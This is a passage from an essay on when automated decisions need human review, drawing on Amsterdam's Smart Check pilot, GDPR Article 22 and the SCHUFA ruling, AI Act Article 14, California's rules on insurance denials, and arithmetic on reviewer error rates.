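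Limiting the reversal to freeways was reasonable on this evidence. Freeways are easy to define, and many passengers can still complete their trips by slower roads. Testing with trained specialists will continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), so Waymo can also collect new evidence more safely than before. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, but this condition doesn't specify a number of closures or a maximum error rate, so Waymo could again return too early.

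### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a tool to help city staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city took more precautions than most. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of privacy, human rights and ethics. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog summary, describes a model of a type designed to be explainable, which used 15 criteria, none of them sensitive characteristics.

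These precautions did not make the system fair. According to The Digital Speaker, it at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city tried to correct the bias, partly by giving some of the training data more weight, but the system then unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. Correcting bias against one group can therefore create a problem for another, so each new version needs to be checked again for every group, including those the old version treated well.

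The city then tried Smart Check on live applications. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the pilot showed the system was still neither fair nor effective. Smart Check had to be compared with the caseworkers who would otherwise choose which applications to investigate. If it only matched them, it would add cost for no benefit, and if it wrongly flagged more people, it would leave applicants worse off.

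The Smart Check pilot ended in September 2023, according to the Algorithm Register. Stopping it was easier than it would have been after full adoption, because it was still a pilot and assisted caseworkers rather than replacing them. But the city could not undo unnecessary investigations that applicants had already been through.

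## Human review as something owed to the person affected

The last premise of the argument for lighter review is that nobody is owed a human decision if the system's record is good enough. Quality control can't test this premise, because it measures the system's errors and the premise is about what the person affected is owed.

Suppose the expense system refuses a junior employee's £900 hotel bill. The company might ask a manager to review the refusal in case it is wrong, which is quality control. It might also do so because the employee is entitled to put their case to someone who can change the outcome, and to know who is responsible for it. If the system never made a mistake, quality control would be pointless, but without a review the employee would still have no way to question the refusal and nobody would take responsibility for it.

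Good results can therefore justify less checking for errors, but they don't settle what the company owes this employee. Whether it owes anything depends partly on the law.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The EU Court of Justice interpreted its Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. The article applies when three conditions hold together:

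1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly.

The Court called the rule a "prohibition in principle", which a company can break even if nobody complains. The rule has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

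The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court had found, however, that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If it were not a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank, which might owe one, would not have the information to give it.

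Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A bank that gave real weight to other evidence might get a different result. Still, an organisation can't assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because its system only "recommends". If staff nearly always follow the recommendation, the system may already be making the decision.

Checking a random sample of decisions doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. If no exception applies, a person has to decide every case with significant effects, and a 10% sample leaves the other 90% to the software. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, a person doesn't have to review every case, but everyone affected can ask for a person to intervene, including those whose cases were never sampled. Sampling does help organisations minimise the risk of errors, which is a separate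 requirement in the regulation's explanatory text.

For the expense company, a refused £900 claim might well count as significant, while a lunch allowance that is £3 too low probably wouldn't.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes this as a change from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against that claim.

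The outcome is uncertain. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

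### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and welfare eligibility. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

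This is mostly quality control in the sense used here, since the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. For some systems, an organisation could probably comply by reviewing a well-designed sample, provided the overseers could also intervene in other cases. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

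These duties do not apply yet. A separate Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Omnibus had received final approval.

### California's rule on denying care

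California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, governs health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

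An insurer therefore can't let software issue denials and have doctors check only a tenth of them, even if the doctors agree with every one they check. The Act also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically, and a sample is well suited to that. The two reviews serve different purposes, and an insurer that does one must still do the other.

| Rule | What people must do | Is a random sample enough? |
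|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, no exception | Decide every case with significant effects | No |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent exception | Reconsider a case when the person affected asks | No, but nobody has to read every case |
| AI Act Article 14, most high-risk systems | Oversee the system and be able to override or stop it | Possibly, depending on the risk |
| AI Act Article 14, remote biometric identification | Confirm each match, normally with two people | No |
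| California's Act | Make every denial, delay or modification of care on medical grounds | No |

### The case for a human whatever the error rate

The moral argument goes further than these laws. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal guide, connects the article with human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

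1. Someone whom a decision seriously affects is owed reasons that they can understand and answer.
2. They are owed a chance to contest the decision before someone who can change it.
3. Someone must be accountable for the decision.
4. Only a person can meet these obligations.
5. Serious decisions therefore need a person, even if software makes fewer mistakes.

An applicant who doesn't know why a bank refused them can't point out that it has confused them with someone else. But software can give reasons too, and people sometimes invent theirs afterwards. The stated reason needs to actually explain the decision, and a person who approves a refusal without knowing how the system reached it can't give one that does.

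The second step is the strongest, because a person may know a relevant fact that no category in the system covers. The junior employee may have booked an expensive hotel because the cheaper one had no step-free access. A low error rate does not settle whether the rule should apply in this employee's case. However, the step supports hearing people who object more than checking every decision. It justifies human review before a decision takes effect only when a later hearing would be useless, as with urgent medical treatment.

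Accountability doesn't clearly require a reviewer for every case either. The company can be responsible for all its system's decisions, and a named executive can answer for releasing the system. Putting a junior reviewer's name on each refusal may weaken accountability if managers blame the reviewer for faults in software the reviewer neither chose nor understood.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Software might one day handle appeals and revise decisions competently. Anyone who values appeals only because they correct mistakes should then accept automated ones, but someone who thinks people owe one another recognition, especially when they use power over one another, can consistently reject them. Error rates can't settle this disagreement, but the disagreement is a good reason to reserve human decisions for serious matters, since dignity does not plausibly require a manager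 to consider a £3 lunch adjustment.

### What compulsory review costs

The opposing argument is that compulsory review takes time and can make decisions worse, because reviewers also overturn right ones. With an error rate p, a catch rate d and a false alarm rate f, review reduces the number of errors only if:

**p × d > (1 − p) × f**

Suppose the expense company's reviewers read all 2,000 claims and overturn every decision they mark as wrong, including 1% of the correct ones, which creates about 20 new errors a week. If they catch 70% of the system's 40 errors, the total falls to about 32. If they catch only 40%, it rises to about 44. They have to catch more than 49% for the review to reduce the total number of errors.

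A more accurate system makes it harder for human review to reduce errors. If the error rate falls to 1%, the system makes 20 errors a week. Reviewers who still catch 70% remove 14 of them but introduce about 20 of their own, leaving the company with 26 wrong decisions after 200 hours of work. Catching a forged invoice may be worth several small new errors, so the error count alone doesn't settle whether review is worthwhile. A second check on overturned decisions would help catch the errors reviewers introduce.

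This is a strong argument against compulsory review as quality control, but it shows only that a duty to the person affected has drawbacks. People accept similar drawbacks elsewhere. Courts, for example, hear defendants whose guilt seems obvious. But review can also make other people wait longer, which is a reason to limit the duty to decisions that matter. The Utah medical board's objection that every refill needs clinical reassessment is harder to classify, because it concerns both patients' safety and what a doctor owes them.

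### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that the evidence suggests people can't. The experiments on reviewer attention described earlier also support this conclusion.

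Green's second and more serious claim is that a rule requiring oversight can legitimise a system that an agency should never have adopted, if the oversight works poorly but looks reassuring. Officials can answer complaints about a flawed welfare algorithm by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision. The vendor can also blame the caseworker, who can blame the software.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. An agency that relied on caseworkers to catch wrongful refusals would have to show that they do catch them, perhaps by running a trial with planted errors.

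One reply is that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles, including protecting dignity and assigning responsibility, and argue that lawmakers should be clear about which they want. A reviewer who catches few errors might still give someone a fair hearing. But Green's objection still applies to reviewers who lack the time or authority to change a decision, because they can't provide a fair hearing either.

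Another reply is that courts can tell real oversight from nominal oversight. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a challenge by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

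The ruling is encouraging, but the drivers had to go to court to get it, and few people will do that over a refused claim. Those who did would also need evidence held by the company. In a related case, six Uber drivers used their GDPR rights to obtain data and information about the platform's automated systems. According to a trade union study reported by Turki, the Digital Omnibus would give employers more grounds to refuse such requests. That would make decisions harder to contest, even if the right to a human reviewer stayed the same.

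Green's burden of proof could also keep out a system that is better than the officials it would replace, since agencies rarely have to prove that existing human decisions are sound. A fair test would compare the system with those officials. Requiring democratic approval makes sense for a city's welfare system but would be excessive for a company's expense claims. Requiring evidence about the reviewers is reasonable in both cases.

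### Review only on appeal

Suppose the expense system refuses 200 claims a week, 20 of them wrongly, and a person reviews only the refusals that employees appeal. If a quarter of the wrongly refused employees appeal, 15 wrong refusals stand each week even if every appeal succeeds. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about wrong payments, so reviewing only appealed refusals is poor quality control.

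Human review on request can still fulfil the duty to the people affected. Under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions, for example, people can ask for human intervention. But employees must know that software made the decision and why, and appealing must be safe and quick enough to matter. A junior employee who has to appeal to their own manager may stay silent. A right of appeal is also of little use to someone who is refused a travel advance the night before a flight.

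Hearing appeals doesn't necessarily take much less time than reviewing every refusal. If 20 employees appeal each week and each hearing takes half an hour, the company spends ten hours on hearings. Reading all 200 refusals at six minutes each takes 20 hours. A company could sensibly do both for large claims.

### Review only of refusals

If a duty is owed to the person affected, it makes sense to focus on decisions that hurt them. California's Act does this. The EU's directive on police data, in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), also refers to an "adverse legal effect", while the GDPR refers to legal effects in general.

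For quality control, the company would still need a random sample of approvals.

If only refusals require human review, a company can save time by replacing them with partial approvals or delays. The system could pay £300 of a £900 hotel bill, or keep asking for another receipt until the employee gives up. California's Act addresses both tactics by covering modifications and delays as well as denials. Some approvals also hurt other people. When ten applicants compete for one subsidised flat, approving one means refusing the other nine, and a reviewer who sees only the approval isn't considering them.

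### A reviewer who always agrees

A reviewer who approves 100 refusals in a row may be careless, or the refusals may all be right. If 10% of the system's refusals are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, the chance of approving 100 in a row is about one in 170. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 61% at the same catch rate. The company can check whether the reviewer is careless with planted errors or blind second readings, as described earlier.

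Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* reproduces the current UK GDPR provision on automated decisions, which refers to "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Uber ruling suggests also checking whether the reviewer had the relevant information, could change the result and had heard from the person affected. A reviewer who met all three conditions could still have given each employee proper consideration while agreeing with the system every time. A minute per case with only the system's verdict to go on would not be proper consideration, even if every refusal was right.

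A company may cite 99% agreement between its reviewers and an AI system as evidence that the system no longer needs checking, but an employee's lawyer may cite the same figure as evidence that people never really decided. If reviewers record their own decisions before seeing the system's, the company can show that the agreement came from independent judgement. This strengthens both the statistical case for lighter review and the company's legal position.

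### Engineers who expect to release the human

Engineers often treat human review as temporary. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking and aviation in March and April 2026. Nearly all said that, by default, a person currently reviews AI output before it is acted on. Many expected that people would instead monitor the system and intervene only occasionally. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

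This is sensible as quality control if the evidence supports each step. The same consultant described engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. After the third obstacle in a test environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course and triggered its emergency stop.

Two interviewees described limits that better performance wouldn't remove. An architect of defence surveillance systems said the obstacle was national law rather than the technology, because the law requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions. An engineering lead at a retail bank described a company policy that requires a person in the loop for every AI system. The bank can change its own policy, while the defence company has to wait for lawmakers, though the architect expected the law to change rapidly in an active conflict.

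Bosch and colleagues chose interviewees for variety, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these views are among engineers. They also mainly studied AI in software engineering, where an output often affects no particular person. This matters for their proposed model, in which oversight beyond what a system's authority requires is "unnecessary friction", with the bank as a partial example. The bank's engineering lead deliberately accepted the friction in exchange for lower risk. If some of that review also lets customers be heard, judging it only by the system's authority leaves out part of the review's value.

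An aviation planner in the same study described a possible use for that hearing. About 10,000 crew members look at the schedules that the company's software produces and "wonder why didn't I get that". The planner establishes trust in the software by measuring outcomes, which can show that the schedules are good overall, but not why a pilot is working on their daughter's birthday or whom to ask about changing it.
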